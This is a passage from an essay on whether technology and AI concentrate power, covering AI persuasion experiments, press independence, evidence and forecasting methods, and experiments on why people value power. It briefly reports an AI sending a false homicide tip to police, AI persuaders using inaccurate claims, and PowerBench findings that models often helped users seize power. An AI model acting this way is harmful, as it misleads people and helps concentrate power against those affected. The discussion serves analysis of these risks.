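| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

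The AI could also get people to act. In another of the 2026 experiments, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinion faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If one voter in ten had such a conversation with the AI, average opinion among all voters would move by about 1.3 points at first, but by only 0.2 points months later. A lasting change would probably take repeated conversations, and a company whose chatbot people consult every day is much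 better placed to provide those than a campaign that contacts them once.

Many people would not spend 15 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot outside an experiment. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys and knew they would be discussing an issue. The experiments also did not test journalists or news reports, so they measure how persuasive AI can be when someone wants it to persuade, not what happens when people ask it for the news.

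Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that rich campaigns could gain most from this persuasiveness if they alone had the best models. If everyone had them, small charities could compete with better-funded rivals. The companies that supply the models would still have power over users, though, because they could decide which positions the models can be used to argue for.

Open-weight models limit that power, along with other advantages of the leading AI companies. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second AI to pick the most persuasive of at least a dozen possible replies. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as an earlier version of GPT-4o. The same method could also help a fraudster whom the companies had turned away.

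### The press as a check on power

If a new medium makes journalists more powerful, power in society as a whole may become less concentrated, because journalists can check people who have more power than they do. Suppose a government holds 70 per cent of the power in a country, its opponents 20 per cent and the press 10 per cent. The Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares, is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. If the press doubles its share at the government's expense, the index falls to 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44.

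This works only if the press is independent. If the government controls it, the two count as one holder with 80 per cent, and the index is 0.68 however they divide that share. A stronger press would then be a better tool for the government, as radio was for the Nazis.

There is good evidence that an independent press can change what governments do. Petrova cites research finding that Indian state governments responded more to crop damage and falling food production where more people read newspapers. In the United States, other researchers found that press coverage of local politics affected both policy and politicians' behaviour. But the press needs other people to have these effects, because an article cannot remove a minister, and it gives readers little power if they can neither vote nor get a hearing in court.

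In the 1990s Vladimiro Montesinos, the head of Peru's secret police, paid media outlets a hundred times as much in bribes as he paid all judges and politicians combined, according to Gentzkow and colleagues. He was buying silence, presumably because he thought the press was the most dangerous check on the government. Petrova cites a study which found that one small independent television channel gave citizens the opportunity to overthrow the regime.

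A ruler who wants to silence the press, like the opponents of the hydrogen bomb, fails if even one party refuses to go along, so the ruler's task is easier when there are fewer outlets. If each outlet independently has a 90 per cent chance of giving in to bribes or threats, the chance that at least one holds out is about 65 per cent with ten outlets, 27 per cent with three and 10 per cent with one. The economies of scale that Russell described reduce the number of outlets, which weakens the press as a check even when no individual journalist becomes less brave.

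If most people in a country got their news from three AI assistants, a government that wanted to control the news would need to pressure only three companies, however many newspapers supplied the facts. The newspapers could still publish what the assistants left out, but they would have to reach readers who no longer sought them out.

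## What counts as evidence that a technology concentrates power

Evidence that a technology concentrated power has to show who held power before it arrived, who held it afterwards, and what would have happened without it. If most people in a country came to get their news from three AI assistants, this alone would not show that AI had concentrated power over the news, because ten years earlier they might have got it from two television channels. Even if they had read fifty newspapers, mergers might have reduced those to three without AI.

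A comparison with somewhere that lacked the technology can supply the last part. Say that the three largest companies' share of the news audience rises from 40 to 55 per cent in the decade after AI assistants arrive. In a similar country that kept the assistants out, the share rises from 40 to 50 per cent. The estimated effect of the assistants is

(55 − 40) − (50 − 40) = 5 percentage points,

which is a third of what the first country's figures suggest on their own. The estimate is only as good as the assumption that the two countries would otherwise have changed in the same way.

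It can also be unclear how concentrated power is to begin with. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and the three richest men have around $1 trillion between them. Yet global income inequality is falling, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. If one company's share rose to 3 per cent over a decade in which several dictatorships became democracies, power would have become more concentrated as measured by corporate income but less concentrated as measured by elections.

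### Stand-ins for power

Wealth is probably the most popular stand-in for power, but it can change much faster than power does. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) reports a comparison that the financier Steven Rattner made when the AI company Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. About 5,300 founders and employees held $433 billion in shares, while the bottom third of American households, about 45 million families, had a combined net worth of $432 billion. The shares had closed that day 17 per cent above the price Anthropic had set the night before. At that earlier price, the stakes would have been worth about $370 billion, less than the households' net worth. The staff's power probably did not rise by a sixth in one day. Net worth also leaves out the households' tens of millions of votes.

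People can also give away wealth while keeping the power that came with it. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, report that Anthropic pledged 5 per cent of its shares to a new public benefit fund. This would look like dispersal in a table of shareholders, but whoever runs the fund will decide what counts as a public benefit. OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested giving a stake of the same size to the US government, which would also transfer more of the control over the money.

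A more direct test is to watch who gets their way when two parties want different things. This works badly when the parties avoid a confrontation. VandeHei and Allen write that the leading AI companies are setting up a system to regulate themselves, with President Trump's approval. What has happened so far could mean that the companies have become too strong for the government to regulate, or that a president who does not want new regulations is using his power to leave them alone.

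A few weeks after Trump endorsed this voluntary system, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The White House then announced that AI companies must report security incidents and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". The announcement is some evidence that the government still has more power than the companies, but a government can announce a rule without enforcing it. Stronger evidence would be how the government responded when it discovered an incident that a company wanted to keep secret.

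### Who chooses the technology

Powerful people strongly influence which technologies anyone builds or buys. Cyrus McCormick bought his moulding machines to defeat a union, and Chinese police bought facial recognition where they had seen unrest. This makes simple comparisons between buyers and non-buyers misleading. Suppose ten rulers are consolidating power and ten are not, and eight of the first group but only two of the second buy a surveillance system. Eight of the ten buyers are then consolidating power, compared with two of the ten non-buyers, even if the system has no effect.

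Natural experiments, such as those using lightning to study mobile phones and terrain to study German radio, largely avoid this problem and are the best way to isolate what a technology does. By design, they also remove the influence of the people who chose the technology, which may be part of what critics have in mind. If powerful people reliably pay for the designs that suit them, new technology will tend to increase their power, even if a randomly chosen technology would not. Changing who funds research might then help more than restricting any particular technology.

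Natural experiments compare places that got a technology with places that did not, so they also miss any effect it had equally on both. This matters most for technologies that change a whole society. For example, a phone network might give protesters 2 units of power wherever there is coverage, and give the national government 5 units across the whole country because its officials can coordinate faster. A comparison between areas with and without coverage would find that protesters gained 2 units, but would miss the government's larger gain because it is the same in every area.

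The date of the measurement also matters. If Schneier is right that nimble newcomers benefit first and large institutions later, a study that ends early will find that power dispersed, and one that ends late may find that it became more concentrated. People who claim that technology concentrates power can then easily defend the claim against any evidence, by treating every concentration as proof and every dispersal as a passing phase. To avoid this, they need to specify before they look at the results whose power they expect to grow, by when, and how they will measure it.

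### Why famous examples mislead

Most general arguments about technology and power rely on famous cases, which are not a random sample. Suppose that 100 out of 200 technologies concentrated power, and that historians remember 30 of those as turning points but only 10 of the other 100. Of the 40 technologies they remember, 75 per cent concentrated power, compared with 50 per cent of all 200.

More generally, let p be the share of technologies that concentrate power, and suppose historians are r times as likely to remember these as the others. The share of remembered cases that support the claim is then

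rp / (rp + 1 − p).

In the example, p is 0.5 and r is 3. If p were only 0.25, half of the remembered cases would still support the claim. Collecting more famous cases would not help, because a thousand of them would have the same bias as forty.

Nobody knows the value of r. It could easily be more than 1, because empires leave archives and monuments, while spectacles and sewing machines changed millions of lives without putting anyone in charge. It might be less than 1 for a writer who likes stories of liberation and remembers the musket better than the siege gun. The remedy is to list the technologies before looking at who gained power. The list could include, for example, every technology that reached a quarter of a country's households in a given century, although that rule would leave out weapons and most industrial machinery.

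### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Historical cases | That a technology can concentrate power, and how | How often this happens |
| Natural experiments | How much difference the technology made between the places compared | What it did to the society as a whole |
| Market shares | How few suppliers there are | Whether customers could manage without them |
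| Tests of AI models | How a model responds to a particular request | Who makes such requests, and whether the help matters |
| Expert surveys | What informed people believe, and how far they agree | Whether they are right |
| Forecasts | What probability follows from a set of assumptions | Whether the assumptions are true |

Good evidence for one part of an argument can make the rest look better supported than it is. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) split the idea that AI could permanently disempower people into three steps and argue that each needs separate support. People would first have to hand important decisions over to AI, then see their own influence shrink, and lose every realistic way of getting it back. A hospital that lets AI schedule its operations has handed over a decision, but its managers may still be able to overrule the system or replace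 it. Figures on how many hospitals use AI are therefore evidence for the first step only.

Sienicki and Sienicki also define a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, but they warn that neither has an agreed unit. Control might still be adequate even if someone could show that the gap was widening, and a gap that stayed the same might already be dangerous. Similarly, evidence that a company's power is growing does not establish that its government can no longer restrain it.

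### Whom AI models help to gain power

If AI models helped some people take power and refused to help others, they could change who holds power without anyone having planned it. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, using 576 requests in which a user asks for help in shifting power. The requests name a goal but no means, so a model could not refuse because the user had proposed a method such as bribery. The paper also includes 192 control requests that would shift no power but that models often refuse for other reasons.

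| What the user asks for | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| To gain power that nobody else loses | 3.1% |
| To make someone else lose power, with no gain to the user | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Control requests | 20.3% |

All 24 models most often refused requests to take power and least often refused requests to gain it harmlessly. The refusal rate for taking power is also 6 percentage points higher than the other two power-shifting rates added together, so the models seem to be responding to more than the separate gain and loss.

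The models refused the control requests almost as often as requests to take power, so the overall refusal rate is weak evidence of their attitude to power in particular. The effect of scale is more informative, because the refusal rate rose from 13.8 per cent when the user wanted to take power from one person to 41.3 per cent when the user wanted to take it from a whole society. The control requests showed no such trend.

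Martorell and colleagues also varied who made the request. Across all power-shifting requests, the models were somewhat more likely to refuse users who were already dominant than newcomers, although the effect was too weak to detect in any single type of request. The odds that a model would refuse to help a user take power roughly doubled when the user was an AI agent instead of a person.

Nationality also had a small effect. The models helped others take power from the United States more readily than they helped American users take power from others, but they favoured Americans when nobody would lose. American and Chinese models had the same biases. When Martorell and colleagues swapped users and targets between the American and Chinese sides, the refusal rate changed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

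These results should slightly reduce the worry that AI models will help whoever wants to dominate everyone else. But the models still gave at least some help with almost 59 per cent of the requests to take power from a whole society. Average refusal rates for power-shifting requests ranged from 1.0 to 35.1 per cent across models, so a would-be autocrat whom one model refused could try others, and would need only one to comply.

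The test was also artificial, because Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning and sent each request only once, whereas a real user could rephrase it or argue. They did not measure how useful the answers were. Usefulness depends partly on who is asking, since a model's plan might help a newcomer with no advisers a lot but gives nothing to a dictator whose advisers could have written the same plan.

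A small bias could still matter if most people used the same model. When Martorell and colleagues weighted the 24 models by usage on the OpenRouter service, GPT-5.6 Luna accounted for 40 per cent of the total. If its developer changed whom the model helped, the change would reach a large share of users at once.

### What experts expect

Researchers can ask experts about things that no experiment can test, including events that have not happened. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey covered 24 risks, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm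 it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. About 80 experts claimed expertise in power centralisation.

These experts gave power centralisation an average severity of 3.47 out of 5. It ranked fourth, but the three risks above it all scored 3.49, so the order of these four means very little. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation at 18 per cent if governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, with a margin of error from about 12 to 25 per cent. Their estimate was 11 per cent if governments and companies took pragmatic and cost-effective measures.

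The chance of catastrophe from power centralisation fell by about two fifths, while the chance from competition between AI developers fell by more than half, from about 17 to 7 per cent. The experts therefore seem to think that power centralisation is harder to prevent. One of them called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often in the best position to benefit from it.

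The experts agreed more about who would suffer than about how likely a catastrophe was. They reached a consensus that AI users are extremely vulnerable to power centralisation. Saeri and colleagues counted a consensus only when more than 60 per cent of answers matched the median and at least 90 per cent were within one point of it, but they set no such threshold for severity. They report that experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks like this one that have no historical record. An average can hide such a split. If four fifths of the experts had said 5 per cent and the rest 70 per cent, the average would also have been 18 per cent, even though no expert had given that estimate.

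Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts, whatever their speciality, which three risks worried them most. Power centralisation was the second most common choice, after weapons and cyberattacks, but only 23.5 per cent chose it. If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, 12.5 per cent would have chosen it.

The 18 per cent estimate covers outcomes other than dictatorship. The survey's definition of power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and its definition of catastrophe covers financial losses above $100 billion as well as a million deaths or "authoritarian lock-in". One expert might have been thinking of monopolies that overcharge their customers and another of a world government that nobody could remove. The survey also compares a future with few safeguards to one with more, rather than a world with AI to one without it.

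The experts may also be too pessimistic. People who worry about a risk are more likely to study it and to volunteer for a survey about it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The experts' opinions may also not be independent. To explain why the risk persists, Saeri and colleagues cite Kulveit and colleagues' argument that power is widely distributed only because economies and states need people. If that argument had already convinced many of the experts, their answers would partly repeat it instead of adding new evidence.

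### How far a forecast rests on judgement

A forecast can define its outcome more precisely than the survey did. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. More than half of this risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or that the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of a company add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's own government could notice it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

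The 23 per cent depends on two conditions. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, must arrive this century, and developers must solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who doubts either condition should give this scenario a lower probability. With a 70 per cent chance of superintelligence, and a 50 per cent chance of solving alignment if it arrives, the result is

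0.7 × 0.5 × 0.23 ≈ 0.08, or 8 per cent.

With chances of 95 and 90 per cent, the result is about 20 per cent. Either way, we would have to add the chance that a few people take control when the conditions do not hold, for example with AI that falls short of superintelligence.

The 23 per cent figure is almost entirely judgement. According to nonplus, it combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The ranges around the estimates are wide.

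Splitting a question into smaller ones can help a forecaster notice a mistake, but the answers are still guesses, and small disagreements can multiply. Suppose a route to power requires four things to happen. A forecaster who gives each a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, for the whole route. One who says 60 per cent each time gets 13 per cent, and one who says 80 per cent gets 41 per cent. With no record of similar events, it would be very hard to show which forecaster was right.

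The estimate is still useful for showing where people disagree. Someone who shares Cotra's worry that a company could hide its lead from the government should raise the 8 per cent. Someone who expects governments to nationalise the leading companies should lower it, but might then have to raise the figure for heads of government.

The 23 per cent figure does not confirm the experts' 18 per cent. Saeri and colleagues asked about harm by 2030, including harm that would leave every government in place, while nonplus considered who would control the future if superintelligence arrived at any time this century.

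### Findings that should change someone's mind

How much a finding matters depends on the exact claim. A single counterexample, perhaps the musket, would refute the claim that technology always concentrates power, but counterexamples can't refute the claim that it sometimes does. The claims worth testing are that technology usually concentrates power, or that it does so under conditions named in advance, such as high cost and central direction.

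A finding supports one of these claims only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Someone who thinks a claim is 50 per cent likely should move to 67 per cent after learning something that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the finding is instead 80 per cent likely when the claim is true and 70 per cent likely when it is false, they should move only to 53 per cent. A high market share early in a technology's life is weak evidence, because the first company to sell almost anything has a high share at first, whether or not it keeps it.

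Confidence should rise considerably if power stayed concentrated after the technology became cheap and its patents expired, while it dispersed in similar places that adopted the technology late or not at all. Confidence should also rise if technologies chosen in advance showed the same tendency as the famous cases. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about AI, governments that come to depend on taxing AI profits should become less responsive to their citizens than similar governments that still depend on taxing wages, and strikes should win fewer concessions in industries where AI can do the strikers' work.

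Confidence that a technology concentrates power should fall if late adopters were just as concentrated as early ones, or if challengers gained as much from the technology as the people already in charge. Some results like this already exist. Governors of American states mostly failed to turn the growing newspaper industry to their party's advantage, and plant managers tended to have more autonomy where software gave them information. For AI, confidence should fall if rulers who automated their armies and offices still had to reward as many supporters as before, or if courts and elected governments kept overturning decisions that AI companies cared about. A government winning such a dispute with a company whose AI its army relies on would be particularly strong evidence, because Cotra would expect the government to lose.

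## Why people value having power

Wanting power, enjoying it and benefiting from it do not always go together. A politician may want office for twenty years and then hate holding it. Another may enjoy office so much that she ignores an illness until it is untreatable. Researchers can measure wanting by what people give up to get power, enjoyment by how they feel while they have it, and benefit by how well their lives go as a result, but most studies measure only one of the three.

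People also differ in whether they want power as a means to something else (instrumental value) or for its own sake (intrinsic value). *Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) quotes Russell's 1938 example of two politicians. One enters politics to get certain measures enacted, while the other wants personal success and adopts whatever programme will bring it. Opponents could satisfy the first by passing his measures, but the second would still want the office.

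### Power as a means

In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as his present means of obtaining some future good. On this view, wanting power is as understandable as wanting money, since both are means to other things. Hobbes also argued that people who would be content with moderate power keep seeking more because they cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what they have. Suppose two rival lords have 10 guards each. One hires 10 more to be safe, so the other does the same. Both now have more power over the local peasants, but neither is safer from the other, and each has to pay 20 guards instead of 10.

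In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that some things are useful to people whatever else they want. He called these primary goods and included the powers that come with offices, along with liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. For example, a seat in the cabinet would help a young woman either protect forests or build motorways, so she can see its value before she knows which she would rather do.

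Office fits this description less well than income does. People can have money and still spend their time as they like, but high office takes up so much time that it suits only some plans of life. Rawls's argument is more convincing for the general power to act, since almost any plan goes better if one can carry it out.

### Wanting to win

Russell thought that most people who were energetic and well-off were motivated more by rivalry than by love of money. In *Icarus*, he observed that two football teams could score many more goals if they cooperated by taking turns kicking the ball over the two goals. Nobody suggests this, because the teams want to win. He thought big business was similar. Two rival oil groups could make more money by combining, but that would "take the zest out of life".

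A person who wants power in order to win wants a positional good, one whose value to its holder depends on others having less of it. If a new machine doubled the output of both oil groups, neither would be any closer to beating the other.

Russell had no data on businessmen's motives, and his example has other explanations. Two companies may decide not to merge because neither trusts the other's accounts, or because one chief executive would lose his job. Researchers have to remove every other benefit of power to show that people want it for its own sake.

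### Paying for the right to decide

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people value the right to make a decision for its own sake. In their experiment, a participant acting as the principal could choose a project herself or hand the choice to another participant, the agent. She stated the minimum effort the agent would have to make for her to hand it over. At that minimum, she should have found keeping the choice and giving it up equally attractive.

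The researchers then turned the two options into lotteries with the same prizes and probabilities for both people, but no decision to make. The principal stated what each lottery was worth to her. If she cared only about money, whether her own or the agent's, the two should have been worth the same. If she instead valued the lottery based on keeping the decision at 100 and the one based on giving it up at 115, she must have been demanding an extra 15 to give up the decision, so the right to decide was itself worth 15 to her. Most principals valued the right to decide in itself.

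However, the decision affected both the principal's pay and the agent's. As Bartling and colleagues acknowledged, the principal may have wanted to control the agent's pay, or she may simply have disliked the agent controlling hers. Two other experiments suggest that love of power was not the main reason. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) tested three motives in France and Japan, and found that self-reliance mattered but the desires for power and for independence from others did not. In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel found that most participants valued these rights because they disliked interference, not because they enjoyed power over others.

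### Paying for power over someone else

Pikulina and Tergiman (2019), in *Preferences for Power*, designed a game in which only power over another person was for sale. They recruited 288 American students and told each one to decide as if she were player A, matched with a player B who had no say. If A did nothing, both received $12.30. If she paid a price p, she could set B's payment at any amount x from $0 to $16.30. Her choice was therefore between

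(12.30, 12.30) and (12.30 − p, x),

where the first number is A's payment and the second is B's. The price varied from −$0.25, a small bonus for choosing, to $2.

A desire for money cannot explain why A would pay a positive price, because paying always leaves her with less. But she might pay out of generosity or spite. Pikulina and Tergiman therefore offered participants the same outcomes again with the amounts fixed. A student who had paid $1 to give her partner $16.30 now chose between $11.30 for herself with $16.30 for her partner, and $12.30 each. She should have given up the dollar again if she cared about her partner's payment, but kept it if she had paid for the act of choosing. Participants kept their money in 55.3 per cent of the cases in which they had earlier paid a positive price.

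Pikulina and Tergiman classified the 178 students whose decisions implied a clear maximum price. Of these, 47.8 per cent would not pay at all, and 27.5 per cent would pay for power but not for any particular outcome. The latter group would pay $1.08 on average, about 9 per cent of what they could have kept. Another 4.5 per cent valued both power and the outcome.

Variations on the game help show why the students paid for power. Almost nobody paid when a charity replaced the other player, so the students did not simply enjoy picking a number. Almost nobody paid when a computer would then set the partner's payment at random, either. The students apparently wanted to decide what happened to someone, not just to affect it. This may be why Neri and Rommeswinkel found so little taste for power. Pikulina and Tergiman point out that participants in that experiment could affect other people's payments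 only by changing the odds.

The game also helps to separate love of power from Russell's rivalry. Some students paid and then left their partner with less than they kept, as someone who wanted to win might do. But when Pikulina and Tergiman offered these students the same unequal outcomes with the amounts fixed, they turned down 72.4 per cent of them, so most of their choices to pay were not attempts to come out ahead.

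Player A determined what B received even by doing nothing, so the game measured the desire for more power rather than for any power at all. Gomez-Martinez and Herz tested whether people want to have some power rather than none, with 1,800 participants in six countries. They first looked for two ways of dividing points between two strangers that a participant liked equally. For example, she might like 2,000 points each as much as a split of 3,000 and 1,500. She could then pay to choose between these two divisions for a new pair of strangers, or let another participant choose. Since she liked both equally and neither changed her own pay, she could gain only the choice itself.

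Gomez-Martinez and Herz found two such divisions for 1,514 people.

| Response to the offer of power | Share of participants | Average amount given up |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to choose | 41.4% | 8.2% of their points, or about 14 pence |
| Would not pay either way | 39.8% | Nothing |
| Paid to avoid choosing | 18.8% | 4.7% of their points, or about 8 pence |

The method fails if a participant secretly preferred one of the divisions, because she would then have a reason to choose other than valuing power. This is a risk for the third of participants whose earlier choices were not fully consistent. Still, nearly one in five participants gave up money to avoid having power, so not everybody wants more of it.

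These experiments measure how much people want power. They don't show that the people who paid for it enjoyed it or were better off, and Russell gave a reason to doubt that they would be. He thought science had upset the balance between our instincts and our circumstances, and he compared the human instincts for power and rivalry to a dog's appetite. Wolves need a fierce appetite because food is hard to find, but dogs inherited it and overeat when food is plentiful. If Russell was right, a technology that makes power easier to get may lead people to take more of it than is good for them.

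### Whether power makes people happier

Kifer and colleagues, in *The Good Life of the Powerful*, surveyed people about their lives in general and about their roles at work, with friends and in romantic relationships. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Power Helps You Live the Good Life*, the survey covered more than 350 people, and those who felt most powerful were 16 per cent more satisfied with their lives than those who felt least powerful. The gap in job satisfaction was 26 per cent, and the gaps in satisfaction with friendships and romantic relationships were smaller.

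The surveys alone cannot show that power causes happiness, because cheerful people may feel more powerful than gloomy people in the same job. Kifer and colleagues therefore also ran experiments that changed participants' sense of power. Feeling powerful made participants feel more authentic, meaning that their behaviour matched their own beliefs and desires, and feeling authentic made them happier. These results depend on whether an experimenter can make someone feel powerful for a few minutes. In some later preregistered studies by other researchers, standard techniques for doing this had no detectable effect on participants' sense of power.

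Even if the results hold, they may have little to do with ruling over people. A carpenter who chooses her own jobs and hours can feel powerful and authentic without giving anyone orders. Kifer and colleagues' explanation fits the power to act better than power over others. Similarly, Neri and Rommeswinkel's participants cared more about avoiding interference than about controlling anyone.

Power may not improve everyone's mood. *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) describes a review of more than 400 studies. The review found that power amplifies emotion. If so, power might make a confident manager happier and an anxious one more anxious.

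### Whether power lengthens or shortens life

Length of life measures one kind of benefit without relying on what powerful people say about themselves. *Do heads of government age more quickly?* (Olenski, Abola and Jena, 2015) compared how long 279 elected leaders from 17 countries and 261 runners-up who never held the office lived after the last election they contested. The leaders lived 4.4 fewer years, but they were also older. Adjusting for life expectancy reduced the difference to 2.7 years, with a margin of error from 0.6 to 4.8.

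That figure includes only people who had already died. When Olenski and colleagues included those still alive, the leaders' risk of death at any given time was 23 per cent higher than that of the runners-up, with a margin of error from no difference to 52 per cent higher. They also warned that sitting leaders may be willing to run again in worse health than their challengers. If so, some of the leaders were already ill, and office did not shorten their lives by as much as the comparison suggests.

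A closer comparison is between candidates who barely won and those who barely lost, since luck may have decided who won. Borgschulte and Vogler (2017), in *Run For Your Life?*, compared 5,711 such candidates for US governor, senator and representative, leaving out those who died in accidents or by violence. The winners lived 2.2 years longer, or just over a year longer after adjusting for age and other characteristics. The published version, *Run for your life?* (2019), also finds a gain of more than a year, with the largest gain for governors.

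Borgschulte and Vogler found no sign that governors died sooner if they had harder jobs, for example because the other party controlled the legislature. But they found that candidates who won by a large margin died earlier than those who barely won or barely lost. This might explain why Olenski and colleagues, who included winners by any margin, got the opposite result. Alternatively, running a country may be worse for one's health than running a state.

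*A response to Andrew Gelman* reports a much larger benefit, with candidates for governor who win a close election living 5 to 10 years longer than those who lose one. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020) reanalysed the data in *No, I don't believe that claim based on regression discontinuity analysis that...* and showed that the result implies an odd pattern, in which a candidate could expect to live about 30 more years after losing by five percentage points, 25 after losing narrowly, 35 after winning narrowly and 30 after winning by five points. A simpler analysis of 311 candidates gave the winners 2.4 extra years, with a standard error of 2.4 years, so the true effect could easily be zero. Gelman adds that a few hundred candidates are too few to detect a realistic effect of about a year.

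Gelman was also sceptical of Borgschulte and Vogler's study. In *Forking paths plus lack of theory* (2017), he objected that researchers can analyse such data in many reasonable ways, some of which will produce a striking result by chance. But the study's sample is much larger, and the effect it reports is much smaller and more believable. High office probably changes how long politicians live by a year or two at most, and the evidence does not settle whether it lengthens or shortens their lives.

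None of these studies isolates the effect of power, because the winner of an election also gains income, prestige and better job prospects. A good life also depends on more than its length. A prime minister might choose office even if she knew it would shorten her life by 2.7 years, and whether her satisfaction in governing should count as a benefit is a separate, ethical question.

### From a few dollars to a country

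People bought very little power in these experiments. At most, a student could decide whether a stranger got $16.30 or nothing, so the results don't show that 27.5 per cent of people would give up 9 per cent of their wealth to rule a country. Someone might pay a dollar to try out a power that would frighten her if other people's lives depended on it.

However, the experiments leave out much of what might attract a ruler. *Allures of Power Data* (Gidseg, 2026) divides the intrinsic value of power into the holder's awareness of having it, the options it gives her over what happens to other people, and their awareness that she has it. In Pikulina and Tergiman's game, the players never learned whose decision had counted, so nobody could admire or fear that person as they might a president, whose power is public.

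Rulers are also not a random sample of the population. Suppose that 27.5 per cent of people love power for its own sake and that they are three times as likely as everyone else to seek office. Their share of the candidates would be

(0.275 × 3) / (0.275 × 3 + 0.725) ≈ 0.53, or 53 per cent.

Gomez-Martinez and Herz found some evidence that the small amounts people paid for power reflect wider political attitudes. Those who paid more tended to think better of rule by a strong leader or by the army, and worse of democracy. This makes their choices harder to dismiss as a product of the laboratory setting, though it does not show that they would seek power themselves.

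People also have stronger instrumental reasons to keep power when they have more to lose. A student who gives up the right to set a stranger's payment has nothing to fear, but a ruler who gives up power may lose his fortune, his freedom or his life. *Survival and longevity of European rulers* counts 673 rulers, mostly monarchs, who lived to at least 40, and 91 of them did not die of natural causes. Not all of these deaths were murders, but a ruler surrounded by rivals has Hobbes's reason to keep power even if he doesn't enjoy it.

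Total power might suit some of the people who want it better than others. Russell thought that a businessman with no competitors left to defeat would find business uninteresting. A ruler who had made himself impossible to remove would also lose interest if he loved winning, but if he loved deciding what happened to other people, he could enjoy his power for the rest of his life.

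## Whether a gain in power should be counted as a benefit

Suppose a technology gives each of 100 people a benefit of 1. It also gives one of them control over the other 99, which is worth 200 to him and leaves each of them worse off by 2. Anyone who adds up the technology's benefits has to decide whether to count the 200.

One option is to count every preference the technology satisfies, including preferences for ruling other people. Another is to leave those preferences out but still count what the people being ruled lose. A third is to treat power over others as a transfer, so that the controller's gain and the others' losses cancel out.

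| Rule | Shared benefit | Controller's gain | Others' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything | +100 | +200 | −198 | +102 |
| Exclude preferences for ruling | +100 | Left out | −198 | −98 |
| Treat power as a transfer | +100 | Cancels | Cancels | +100 |

The controller is better off under all three rules, which differ on whether his gain belongs in the total for society. Without the control, the technology would score +100. The control adds 2 to that if we count everything, subtracts 198 if we exclude his preference, and makes no difference if we treat it as a transfer. None of the totals shows that 99 of the 100 people end up worse off, since each of them gains 1 from the technology and loses 2 from the control.

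### Counting every satisfied preference

Counting everything requires some way to compare how strongly different people want things. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi judged this by the risks people take. Someone who pays $5 for a one-in-1,000 chance of winning $1,000 must value the prize at least 1,000 times as much as the $5. A person who risks his life to get a university education evidently wants it very much, and Harsanyi thought society should give such a desire high priority.

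The same method gives ambition great weight. A general who attempts a coup with a one-in-ten chance of success, and expects to die if he fails, must value ruling at least nine times as much as staying alive.

One reason to count the general's desire anyway is that the calculation already includes the harm he does, which is the 198 in the example. According to *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000), the philosopher J. J. C. Smart held that no pleasure is bad in itself, and that we find sadists repugnant because in practice they always do harm.

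Another argument asks what people would choose if they did not know who they would be. With an equal chance of being any of the 100, a person could expect

0.01 × 201 + 0.99 × (−1) = 1.02,

compared with 1 from the same technology without the control. Someone who cared only about the average would accept the control. Harsanyi derived utilitarianism from a premise of this kind in 1953. Chang replies that it begs the question to assume that such a gamble is the right test of a moral principle. Many people would also refuse the gamble, because it offers an average gain of 0.02 in return for a 99 per cent chance of ending up worse off than before.

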